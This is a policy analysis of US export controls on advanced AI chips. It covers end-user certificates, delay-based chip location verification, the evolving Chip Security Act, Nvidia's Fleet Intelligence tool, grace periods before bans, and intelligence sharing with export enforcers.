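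The form is more useful once someone suspects a diversion. Inspectors would know which building to visit and which machines to look for, and if the machines were missing, the buyer would have to explain a specific false statement. ECRA prohibits false certifications to the Commerce Department, including those submitted through an exporter. A signed ban on resale would also help prosecutors prove that a violation was willful, because the broker could no longer claim they didn't know the chips had to stay in Malaysia.

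A false certificate may also be easier for another country to punish than a breach of American export rules. In the $390 million server case, Singapore prosecutors charged the three suspects with fraud, alleging that they misled the suppliers about where the servers would end up. A local court can decide whether someone lied to a supplier without enforcing US export law, and a signed certificate would be strong evidence of what the buyer promised.

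## Should chips have to report their own location?

An end-user certificate commits a buyer to an address, but BIS still has to send someone to see whether the chips are there. Location verification would let BIS check remotely, by timing how long a chip takes to respond to a message from a nearby server. A quick response is strong evidence that the chip is not in China, but it doesn't show which building the chip is in or who is using it. The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to add to the defense bill, would require safeguards against diversion for AI chips sent abroad. Recent versions would let Commerce accept audits or signed statements instead of signals from the chips.

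### How a delay becomes a distance

The method depends on a secret key that each advanced AI chip carries and can use to prove its identity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains how a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, would use the key. The server sends the chip a challenge, such as a new random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and measures how long the reply took. An old reply would not work because the challenge is new each time.

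The signature matters because serial numbers are easy to fake. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already left. Such a replica could not sign a reply, even if it fooled an inspector.

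Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the message has to go out and come back. So:

maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,000 kilometers of the server. The chip spends some of that time signing, so the true distance is shorter.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. The nearest part of China, the southern tip of Hainan island, is almost 2,000 kilometers away, and a reply from there would take nearly 20 milliseconds. A chip in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, might reply in 2 milliseconds, which would put it within 200 kilometers and rule out China. If someone moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, its replies would take at least 26 milliseconds.

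A slow reply proves much less, because cables don't run in straight lines and busy networks add delays. A chip that takes 26 milliseconds to answer could be in Shenzhen or on a congested network in Johor. Delay can therefore rule a place out, but it can't show exactly where the chip is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not a licensed data center from a warehouse across town.

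Smugglers can easily delay a reply, but that only makes a chip look farther away. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor, they would need an unusually fast connection, the chip's secret key or control of a landmark. The operator can guard against fast connections by assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. This would raise the estimate of the Johor chip's maximum distance from Singapore from 200 kilometers to 300, which still rules out China.

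Stolen keys are harder to guard against. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key. They propose identifying chips by characteristics of the hardware. Their prototype recognized up to 100 percent of chips in small tests, but a system for export controls would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

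GPS is more precise, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that location estimates based on communication delays are harder to falsify and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

### How many servers would it take?

One landmark can rule out China if it is close enough to the chip. Narrowing down the chip's location takes several landmarks, usually at least three. Each reply defines a circle around a landmark, and the chip must be in the area where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this area as a region of possible locations.

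The slower the network, the closer a landmark has to be to a chip. If replies take twice the theoretical minimum, a landmark can confirm that a chip is outside China only if the chip is less than half as far away as the nearest part of China. The landmark in Singapore could do this for chips up to about 980 kilometers away, which covers peninsular Malaysia and Jakarta. Another in Bangkok, roughly 800 kilometers from China, could do it for chips within about 400 kilometers. A handful of landmarks could therefore cover the region's main data center hubs, with a few more in case one failed or someone tampered with it.

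Ruling out China would be harder for a chip in Hanoi, which is only about 130 kilometers from the Chinese border. Even with a landmark in the city, a reply would have to arrive within 1.3 milliseconds, including the time the chip took to sign it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests using satellite links near such borders, although the chips' owners would probably have to install antennas.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the necessary firmware, the basic software built into the chip, would cost less than $1 million, and that a network of landmarks, which chip companies would set up under their plan, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is 7 percent of the extra $179 million that BIS wants for enforcement. But someone would still have to investigate suspicious replies.

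CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Its authors assessed five types of location check and found that only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software all fell short on security. The authors then compared the two remaining methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. In none of them did inspections find more diverted chips per dollar, according to Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

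That result is a good reason to use signals to decide where to send inspectors, as CSET recommends. It doesn't show how much smuggling the signals would prevent. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner that the size of the deterrent effect was unknowable, and the report warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

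The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, gave Commerce little choice of method. Every controlled AI chip, and every computer containing one, would have needed location verification before being exported or transferred abroad. Commerce would have had 180 days to impose the requirement. License holders would also have had to report credible information that a chip had moved, reached a different user or been tampered with.

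A draft from that July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year and added alternatives to signals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version unanimously in March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered another as an amendment to the defense bill. The amendment, on file with the U.S. House of Representatives, lists four kinds of safeguard that Commerce could accept:

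- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American company that controls the chips or another organization that Commerce considers reliable
- timed signals between the chips and a trusted landmark
- any other method that can show with "significant confidence" that the chips have not gone to a barred country

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main passages of the committee's version.

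| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | Location verification | Commerce chooses from several methods | Commerce chooses, and can vary the method by region and company |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Duty to report | License holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require a report when a check fails to rule out diversion | Commerce may require such a report |
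| First review of stronger safeguards | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| After the review | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The later versions set a test that signals are better suited to. In 2025 the test was whether a chip was at the location in its license application, which a method accurate to 20 miles can't establish. In 2026 it became whether the chip had been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", which includes China. According to Faisal, Elizabeth Warren described the aim in similar terms at the Huang hearing, saying the United States should tag every chip it exports so that officials can tell which country it goes to.

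But Commerce would not have to require a tag. It could ask for signals from a new cloud company in Malaysia and accept a signed statement from an established American one in Ireland, which would sensibly match the checks to the risk. It could also accept periodic audits in Malaysia. Rehman, a blogger who says they have no legal experience, correctly points out that periodic audits need not be unannounced.

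The change to the reporting duty could matter more than the choice of method. Under the 2025 bill, a company had to report only if it obtained credible information about a diversion, which gave it another reason not to look. The committee's version would make a failed check reportable even if no one knew why it had failed. The June amendment lets Commerce decide whether to require these reports. If it chose not to, a seller could see 300 servers stop responding and have no duty under the new rule to tell BIS.

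If the June wording became law this December, Commerce would have to recommend safeguards by July 2027, propose a rule by September and impose the requirement by December. Stronger safeguards might not become mandatory until the end of 2030. The rule would cover data center chips when someone exports or transfers them, but not chips in the United States. It also appears to leave out chips already abroad unless someone transfers them again, which could exclude many of Megaspeed's chips.

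The final text had not been released by December 5, but Faisal's summary lists inventory monitoring as an alternative to tracking, which suggests that Commerce would still be able to choose between the two.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can help check where chips are. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. The tool uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are in authorized places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

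On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free, so cost should not be much of an obstacle. Nvidia has not given a start date, according to Voltgrid News.

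Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips, while Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Installing the tool has so far been optional, so the chips it covers are unlikely to be the ones most at risk of diversion. The 100,000 figure measures how widely customers use the tool, not how well it detects smuggling.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. If Nvidia had imposed this requirement in 2023, Megaspeed would have had to accept monitoring to get its certification. But a shell company that buys servers from a reseller and never seeks Nvidia's endorsement might still escape notice.

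Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, and finding evidence of diversion could reduce its sales or lead to an investigation. CSET recommends having an independent organization, certified by BIS, run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. It also wants a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise a chip could send an accurate reply without anyone knowing whether it was in the right country.

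### Is it feasible?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do what it required. *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review interview, quotes his account of their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

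Foster acknowledged that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account is secondhand and supports his own bill, but it is believable because Nvidia plans to require location checks for its overseas cloud customers and so evidently thinks it can carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald also report a successful, though rudimentary, prototype on H100s.

The association's argument that the mandates are untested is stronger. Fleet Intelligence has mostly served customers who wanted it, whereas an export control system would face people trying to defeat it. Some of the confidence on the other side comes from companies that could profit. GeoComply, which sells location checks, urges Congress to pass the bill and presents the technology as ready to use in *The Chip Security Act* (2026).

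The recent versions of the bill don't require real-time tracking. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, argues that such tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque data centers. Checking a million chips once a day would average about 12 checks a second worldwide, which a network of landmarks could easily handle. Getting the messages through every data center's security systems would be harder.

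The article also argues that a chip's location means little without context. That was true in Megaspeed's case, because location checks could not have shown whether the company was really Chinese.

### When a chip doesn't answer

A chip can reply only when it is running and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method is of little use during shipping and storage, so smugglers could send servers to China before anyone switched them on. They could then keep the chips off the internet or block the messages.

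Supporters reply that a chip's failure to respond is itself a warning sign. How useful that sign is depends on how often honest owners' chips stop responding. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the owner of the 2,400 H100s in the Malaysian order would replace about 11 a year. Network faults and maintenance would temporarily stop others from responding, but if all 2,400 stopped permanently, hardware failure would be very unlikely to explain it.

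If the smugglers had connected the servers at the rented data center before inspectors arrived, someone running daily checks could have noticed that they had stopped responding within a day or two of their removal, perhaps while they were still at a port or at sea. If the smugglers had never connected them, a deadline for the first reply would have exposed the problem later. The servers might have reached China by then, but the supplier would have known to refuse another order from the same buyer. A shell company would be less useful to smugglers if it could place only one large order.

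Location reporting would work only if someone treated a chip's failure to report as a reason to investigate. The March and June texts both require Commerce to allow "reasonable time" to check or repair a safeguard before a failure becomes reportable. Allowing a few days would filter out most network problems, but a month would probably be long enough for the servers to get to China.

Some lawful owners also keep their chips offline. To protect its data, a bank or government agency may run an air-gapped data center, which has no connection to outside networks. A rule that treated a failure to report as proof of smuggling would penalize these owners. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that these owners could use on-site audits instead. Smugglers could claim to run air-gapped data centers too, so BIS would need to approve the exemption before delivery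 and then inspect the site without warning.

### Security holes and foreign buyers

Software that lets an outside server contact a chip could create a new way to attack it. Avellar and Grunewald's design limits this risk by giving the location software only a narrow connection to the rest of the chip. To prove its location, the chip needs to reveal only its identity and the timing of its reply, not the data or AI model it is working on. A programming mistake could still expose more than the designers intended.

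Critics have compared the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read messages. The CAIS Action Fund replies that location verification needs no such access, and that companies would hold the location data and contact the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The first point is persuasive, but the second is incomplete, because both the May 2025 bill and the June 2026 amendment would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip sent abroad. That record would help investigators, but foreign buyers may not want the US government to have it.

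Buyers might worry even more that the United States could switch their chips off. The 2025 bill directed Commerce to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. The June amendment drops that study and specifies that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, changes to hardware or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's security. This is weaker than a ban because the amendment also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers.

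Buyers who object to location tracking may look for chips made outside the United States. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that a tracking requirement could backfire if the goal is to preserve American leadership in AI. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. Nvidia's large market share gives buyers few alternatives for now, but a country planning data centers for the next decade may care who could gain control of its chips.

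The June amendment tries to deal with this risk in two ways. Commerce would have to compare American chips with foreign competitors every year, and could waive the requirements only if it found that they placed an undue burden on American companies, that the safeguards conflicted with national security interests, and that its existing powers could not deal with untracked foreign chips. Commerce could also recommend looser export rules for chips with safeguards. A lawful buyer might accept location checks in return for a faster license, but the amendment does not guarantee one.

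Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans to go further and introduce a bill in 2027 to require licenses for operating advanced AI chips. A system would verify a chip's license before the chip could connect. A smuggled chip without a valid license would then be much less useful, whereas location reporting alone would only show that it was missing. But a government that could withhold a license from a smuggler might also be able to withhold one from a lawful foreign customer, and buyers already have this fear about a kill switch.

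## Would shorter grace periods stop buyers from stockpiling before a ban takes effect?

Chinese companies have also acquired large numbers of AI chips lawfully, by buying them before a ban took effect. Inspections and location checks can't prevent these purchases, because they are legal. Shortening the grace period between a new control's announcement and the date it takes effect would allow fewer of them. But in the best-documented rush, before the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, buyers placed their orders before any announcement, and there was no grace period to shorten. Shorter grace periods would also do little against smuggling, which mostly involves chips that Chinese buyers already can't lawfully have.

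### Warnings, transit exemptions and compliance periods

Several different delays are called grace periods. The one that allows stockpiling is the warning time, which runs from when buyers learn of a coming control, through an announcement or a leak, until it takes effect. A savings clause lets shipments already in transit complete their journey. A compliance period gives companies extra time to meet particular duties, such as getting a license for a service they already provide.

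BIS's November 2026 rule on Southeast Asia and remote access includes all three kinds of grace period. BIS made the rule public on November 16 and put it into effect on November 19, giving three days of official warning. Morrison Foerster reports a 30-day savings clause for shipments that meet certain conditions. Data centers that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

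The 90-day grace period allows less stockpiling than it might seem to. The data centers can keep serving their Chinese customers during it, but they can't import more chips for them without a license. Those customers can train models sooner than planned, but they can't store computing time for later.

### What a 120-day window would let in

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with the October 2023 export rules. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the company at one point expected to sell more than a million H20s in China in 2024, for $12 billion. That is about 2,700 chips a day, at $12,000 each. If buyers keep to their usual pace:

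chips bought before the ban = daily shipments × days of warning

With 120 days of warning, about 330,000 more H20s would reach China, compared with 82,000 with 30 days and about 8,000 with three days. The 120-day figure is more than twice the median estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, though an H20 is much less powerful than most smuggled chips.

A savings clause lets in far fewer chips, because it covers only those already on their way. If each trip takes five days, about 13,500 H20s are in transit at any time. Giving them 30 days to arrive doesn't increase that number, as long as the exporter can't load more after the cutoff.

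Buyers who expect a ban will probably order faster than usual. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that began on January 27, 2025, all before the government imposed a license requirement on April 9. That is about $64 million a day. Nvidia's sales of all products in China and Hong Kong had averaged about $47 million a day over the previous fiscal year, based on the $17.11 billion total in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*.

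An increase of about a third doesn't prove that there was a rush, because Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was 69 percent higher than a year earlier. A more revealing figure is the additional $2.5 billion of H20s that Nvidia said the restriction stopped it from shipping before the quarter ended on April 27. A 19-day grace period would have let in roughly 200,000 more chips, or about 11,000 a day, four times the pace in the example. Companies often ship more at the end of a quarter, so Nvidia might not have kept up that pace for 120 days.

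### What buyers did before past restrictions

| Restriction | Announced or notified | Binding from | Official warning | Evidence of a rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 rule, five Nvidia data center chips | October 17, 2023 | October 23, 2023 | 6 days | Nvidia tried to deliver 2024 orders early |
| October 2023 rule, most other items | October 17, 2023 | November 17, 2023 | 31 days | Unclear |
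| AI Diffusion Rule | January 13, 2025 | May 15, 2025, but never enforced | 122 days | Unclear |
| H20 license requirement | April 9, 2025 | April 9, 2025 | None | At least $16 billion of orders in the preceding months |
| Affiliates Rule, after its suspension | November 2025 | January 10, 2027, unless extended again | 14 months | Unclear |
| November 2026 rule | November 16, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | 3 days | Too early to judge |

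In October 2023, the government shortened the grace period it had announced for a new rule, which was due to take effect on November 17. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some 2024 orders before the deadline. Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu had ordered more than $5 billion worth of chips for 2024.

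On October 23, the government told Nvidia that the controls on its most powerful data center chips (the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S) were effective immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The earlier date did not apply to the RTX 4090, a graphics chip sold mainly to gamers, which Nvidia (2023) had also listed as covered by the rule. TechNode's *US tells Nvidia to immediately cease AI chip exports to China* (2023) reported that customers such as Tencent and ByteDance could no longer get AI products from Nvidia.

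This is good evidence that cutting a grace period can stop sales. Nvidia might not have been able to deliver all $5 billion in the remaining 25 days, but it was trying to deliver part of it.

The H20 case shows the limits of that approach. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 for a possible ban, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. They asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May 2025. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reports that Chinese companies placed at least $16 billion in H20 orders in the first three months of 2025. That is nearly as much as Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong in the previous fiscal year.

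Buyers were probably responding both to fear of a ban and to demand for the low-cost models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips*, a Reuters report, links the surge in orders to DeepSeek, but demand for its models doesn't explain why buyers wanted a year's supply by May. Tom's Hardware suggests that buyers were reacting to the AI Diffusion Rule, but that seems less likely because the rule's new license requirements mainly affected more powerful chips going to other countries.

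The Diffusion Rule had the longest official warning of any new chip control in the table. A buyer in Malaysia who expected to need a license had four months to order without one. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that goods already aboard a carrier on May 15 could still go ahead if they arrived by June 14. It is hard to tell from Nvidia's sales whether many buyers ordered early, since demand was rising anyway. BIS dropped the rule on May 13, two days before companies would have had to comply.

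BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, the 50 percent ownership test for Entity List restrictions, in November 2025, after it had been in force for about six weeks. The rule was due to take effect again on November 9, 2026, but BIS extended the suspension in a notice filed four days earlier. Affected companies will have had 14 months to buy goods that the rule would have kept from them. The suspension probably weakens AI chip controls only slightly, because any company with its headquarters or parent in China needs a license for the chips anyway.

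### The proposals for faster controls

In his December 2024 CSIS analysis, Gregory Allen called delay one of the greatest weaknesses of US export controls and argued for "speedy, simple, and frequently updated" controls, even if they were less carefully designed. He did not propose a maximum number of days, and his main example shows why limiting official grace periods would not be enough.

The example is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need to keep their processors supplied with data. In late July 2024, Reuters reported that the United States would probably restrict it. By early August, Chinese companies had begun stockpiling it on a massive scale. The government published the restrictions on December 2, so buyers had about four months' warning before any official grace period could begin.

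The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed a technically skilled government team that would predict which AI inputs will matter in six months and act before buyers can stockpile them, according to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Institute for Progress researcher US export controls on H20 chips were overdue* (2025). This addresses the problem better than a shorter grace period would, but Chinese companies can make the same predictions, as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent did with the H20.

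The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has defended short delays. In its October 2023 rule, it responded to a request for more time by arguing that a six-month delay to its 2022 controls would have let Chinese companies acquire important chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers (BIS, 2023). It chose a 30-day delay for most of the 2023 rule. For its January 2025 rule on foundries, it allowed about two weeks, from January 16 to January 31 (BIS, 2025).

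BIS can move faster without a new law because ECRA exempts its rules from the usual federal requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delayed effective date. BIS can also notify a company directly, as the government did with Nvidia in 2023 and 2025. That could help after a leak, when a full rule might still be months away. But the notices would have to go to every major seller, or buyers could turn to a company that hadn't received one.

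### The case for giving companies time

When it imposes a new export control, the US government usually gives American companies a few weeks to ship goods that customers have already ordered and sometimes paid for, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs*. Without that time, a seller may have to refund the customer and find another buyer.

How much a shorter grace period costs a chipmaker depends on whether it can sell the chips to someone else. Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reported that when the government brought forward the 2023 controls, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because worldwide demand was so strong. In the *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, by contrast, Nvidia complained that it had no grace period to sell its H20 inventory and that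 the chip had no market outside China. It took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

That is a real loss, but a grace period would have reduced it by letting the chips go to the buyers the control was meant to stop. If the government thinks a seller deserves protection, it could compensate the seller without letting the chips through. Taxpayers might reasonably object to covering Nvidia's loss, though, because Nvidia accepted the risk when it designed the H20 for a market that Washington had already restricted twice.

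Companies also need time to understand the rules. One commenter on the 2022 controls told BIS that only a small number of experts could fully follow them, and that others might block lawful trade to be safe. Another observer found that BIS didn't seem ready to answer questions about its own rule. BIS disputed the first complaint but simplified the controls anyway. A distributor can't trace the ownership of hundreds of customers in three days, so a sudden rule may interrupt honest sales for weeks.

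BIS could reduce that harm without giving Chinese buyers time to stockpile. For example, it could ban shipments immediately but give companies longer to set up new reporting systems. Clear guidance on the first day would also help companies more than an extra month without it.

Public comments can catch mistakes in a rule, some of which last longer than any grace period. Under the 2022 controls, Nvidia was able to design the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits and sell them in China for about a year. Experts might have spotted that gap in a draft, but publishing one would also have shown Chinese buyers exactly which chips to order. BIS therefore prefers to put urgent controls into effect first and revise them afterward. It received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 controls and used them in the 2023 revision. For the November 2026 rule, BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027,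 two months after the rule took effect.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo took a different approach with the AI Diffusion Rule, which was issued a week before the Biden administration left office and had a 120-day comment period. Export Compliance Daily reported that she hoped the incoming administration would use the full period and expected it to make changes. The long delay let the new administration drop the rule before it disrupted sales around the world, but companies had already spent four months preparing for requirements that never applied.

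Allied governments also need time to match US controls. Raimondo said those controls had to ensure that China couldn't buy the same goods from Japan, South Korea or Europe. This matters most for memory and chipmaking equipment, where foreign companies are major suppliers. Two of the three companies that dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. The United States can act quickly on finished AI chips with less risk that a foreign seller will step in, because Nvidia has most of that market. Negotiations with allies also give a plan more time to leak, so BIS would do best to keep them short or impose its own controls while they continue.

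### What changes for smugglers

Smugglers don't need a grace period for chips they intend to ship illegally, like the H100s in the Malaysian order. A ban without warning may even increase their business, since a company that hasn't stockpiled enough chips has more reason to pay a broker.

Grace periods can help smugglers when the new control applies to the countries they buy through. If BIS had allowed 120 days before its November 2026 license requirement for Malaysia began, a shell company there could have placed one more large order and closed in time. With three days' notice, it would have had trouble buying 300 servers unless the supplier already had them ready to ship.

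## What could intelligence agencies share with export enforcers and companies?

A shell company can place a large order and close before BIS has heard of it. US intelligence agencies might notice it sooner, because they can trace its owners, follow its payments and intercept messages about the shipment. But they have had other priorities. Several proposals would have them pass more of what they learn to BIS, which could then warn the seller or ask a foreign customs service to hold the goods. A small version of this would cost little. The main difficulties are that BIS has few people to act on warnings, and that agencies can rarely show a seller or a court how they know something.

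BIS currently receives intelligence mostly piecemeal. In *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence*, former US intelligence officer Chung (2025) describes one-off reports that arrive by email, phone or briefing book, and assessments of violations that have already happened. Chung adds that intelligence staff join investigations of particular companies, but only temporarily.

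Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap. Grunewald and Fist note that such researchers uncovered large-scale smuggling to Russia with help from Ukrainian soldiers, who collected Russian military hardware. In China, nobody is collecting servers from data centers, and people who look for smuggled chips risk retribution from the state.

### Two offices that opened in 2012

The Obama administration opened two offices in March 2012 to bring intelligence into export control. According to the White House's *Latest Steps to Implement the President's Export Control Reform Initiative*, the Information Triage Unit at the Commerce Department provides information to officials deciding on license applications. The Export Enforcement Coordination Center deals with suspected violations. The Department of Homeland Security runs the center, and the FBI and Commerce help lead it.

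The center has to keep agencies' cases from interfering with each other, for example when the FBI is recruiting an informant at a company that BIS is about to raid. It is also responsible for passing information between law enforcement and intelligence agencies, according to a government web page, *Export Control Enforcement*. By September 2025 it had partnerships with 25 federal agencies, according to its entry in the federal data catalog, *Export Enforcement Coordination Center*. But Chung writes that in practice its role has mostly been limited to preventing interference between cases.

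The Information Triage Unit helped review license applications. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist pointed out that such reviews did little against AI chip smuggling, because few people apply for a license to do something the rules ban. The Malaysian order needed no license, so the unit had no reason to look at it. That objection is weaker now because, since November 2026, sellers have needed licenses for most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The unit could check those buyers before delivery, but it would still miss a buyer in India, which the new rule does not cover.

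### A higher priority and a joint team

Intelligence agencies decide what to collect partly based on a classified list, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. Grunewald and Fist want the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the agencies, to make export enforcement a top priority on it. Chung also wants it on the list, and expects agencies to keep treating the work as secondary unless the White House and Congress give it sustained support. A higher ranking would not create more analysts, so an analyst who spends a month tracing servers through Johor would have to drop other work.

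Grunewald and Fist suggest five tasks for intelligence agencies: mapping smuggling networks, estimating how many chips move through each country, finding weak points in distribution, investigating past diversions, and warning of imminent ones. An estimate of smuggling routes could help BIS decide where to post officers for the next year. A warning about a shipment might be useless after two days, so the agencies would need a much faster way to get it to BIS.

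Both proposals therefore include a joint team, possibly at the coordination center. Chung would start with about ten people from the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images. The images might show whether a supposed data center has enough cooling equipment for 2,400 chips. Agency heads could set up the team by written agreement, without a new law or budget. The Director of National Intelligence would lend the team secure rooms and computers until BIS had enough of its own.

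The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan told the Commerce Department to work with intelligence agencies to find where chips were being diverted, and to step up checks there, especially in countries without an export control officer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement* (2025). Chung criticizes the plan for not explaining how to do this.

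### Warnings for sellers and banks

Agencies could also remove the secret details from intelligence and give the rest to companies. Chung suggests telling exporters about naming patterns among shell companies, places where diversion is common and typical ways of buying. He cites the US release of intelligence about Russia's military buildup before the invasion of Ukraine as a precedent. But that release was partly meant to attract publicity, whereas smugglers who read a public warning about company names can choose different ones. BIS would do better to send such details privately and publish only warning signs that are expensive to hide, such as the lack of an electricity contract.

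Nvidia is well placed to receive private warnings because it has a new vice president for global intelligence. A small distributor in Malaysia is less likely to employ anyone who has a US security clearance or whose job is to read warnings.

Banks can contribute evidence that sellers don't see. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's FinCEN bureau, and many dollar payments pass through a US bank even when the buyer and seller are both in Asia. Chung wants BIS to use the Treasury's financial intelligence when it reviews licenses. Banks don't see the cargo, however, so they need to know what to look for in the payments. In 2023, FinCEN and BIS asked banks to mark reports of suspected export evasion with a common search term, which makes the reports easier to find.

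### One lead, from a new company to a courtroom

Suppose a company registered in India six weeks ago orders 300 servers for $120 million, the same size as the Malaysian order. The NSA intercepts a message in which a broker in Shenzhen tells a freight agent to expect the servers. Separately, a US bank reports that a Hong Kong trading firm has sent the new company $30 million. The payment alone would prove little, since honest startups also raise money abroad. A joint team could connect it to the message within hours, but separate agencies might hold the two pieces of information for months without connecting them.

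The team must now warn the seller without revealing the message. BIS could notify the seller that this sale requires a license. If asked why, it could point to the company's age and lack of premises, which anyone could check. The seller would then have to stop, and could no longer claim ignorance if it shipped anyway. But the broker may wonder why the order failed and change phones. The NSA might object to the warning if it valued the broker's messages about Chinese military customers more than stopping 2,400 chips.

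If the servers have already left the factory, a warning to the seller is too late. BIS can detain goods at an American port, but many servers never pass through one. Indian customs officers would have to hold a shipment leaving Chennai, and a tip that it will leave sometime this month would not be enough. They would need a container number and a reason under Indian law, such as a false declaration.

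Prosecutors then have to build a case without the intercepted message. They can use the message to decide where to look, then obtain the bank's payment records, the seller's emails and the shipping documents through ordinary legal channels. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve an unclassified summary in place of a secret document. If the judge decides the defendant needs the original and the government refuses to hand it over, the judge can dismiss the charge.

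Stopping the shipment early also makes the case harder to prove. If the servers never leave the factory, prosecutors must show that the broker attempted or conspired to send them to China. Waiting until the servers are on a ship to Shenzhen produces much better evidence, but agents may lose the chips. When the aim is to keep chips out of China, stopping the shipment and accepting a weaker prosecution usually makes sense. BIS can put the buyer on the Entity List without a conviction.

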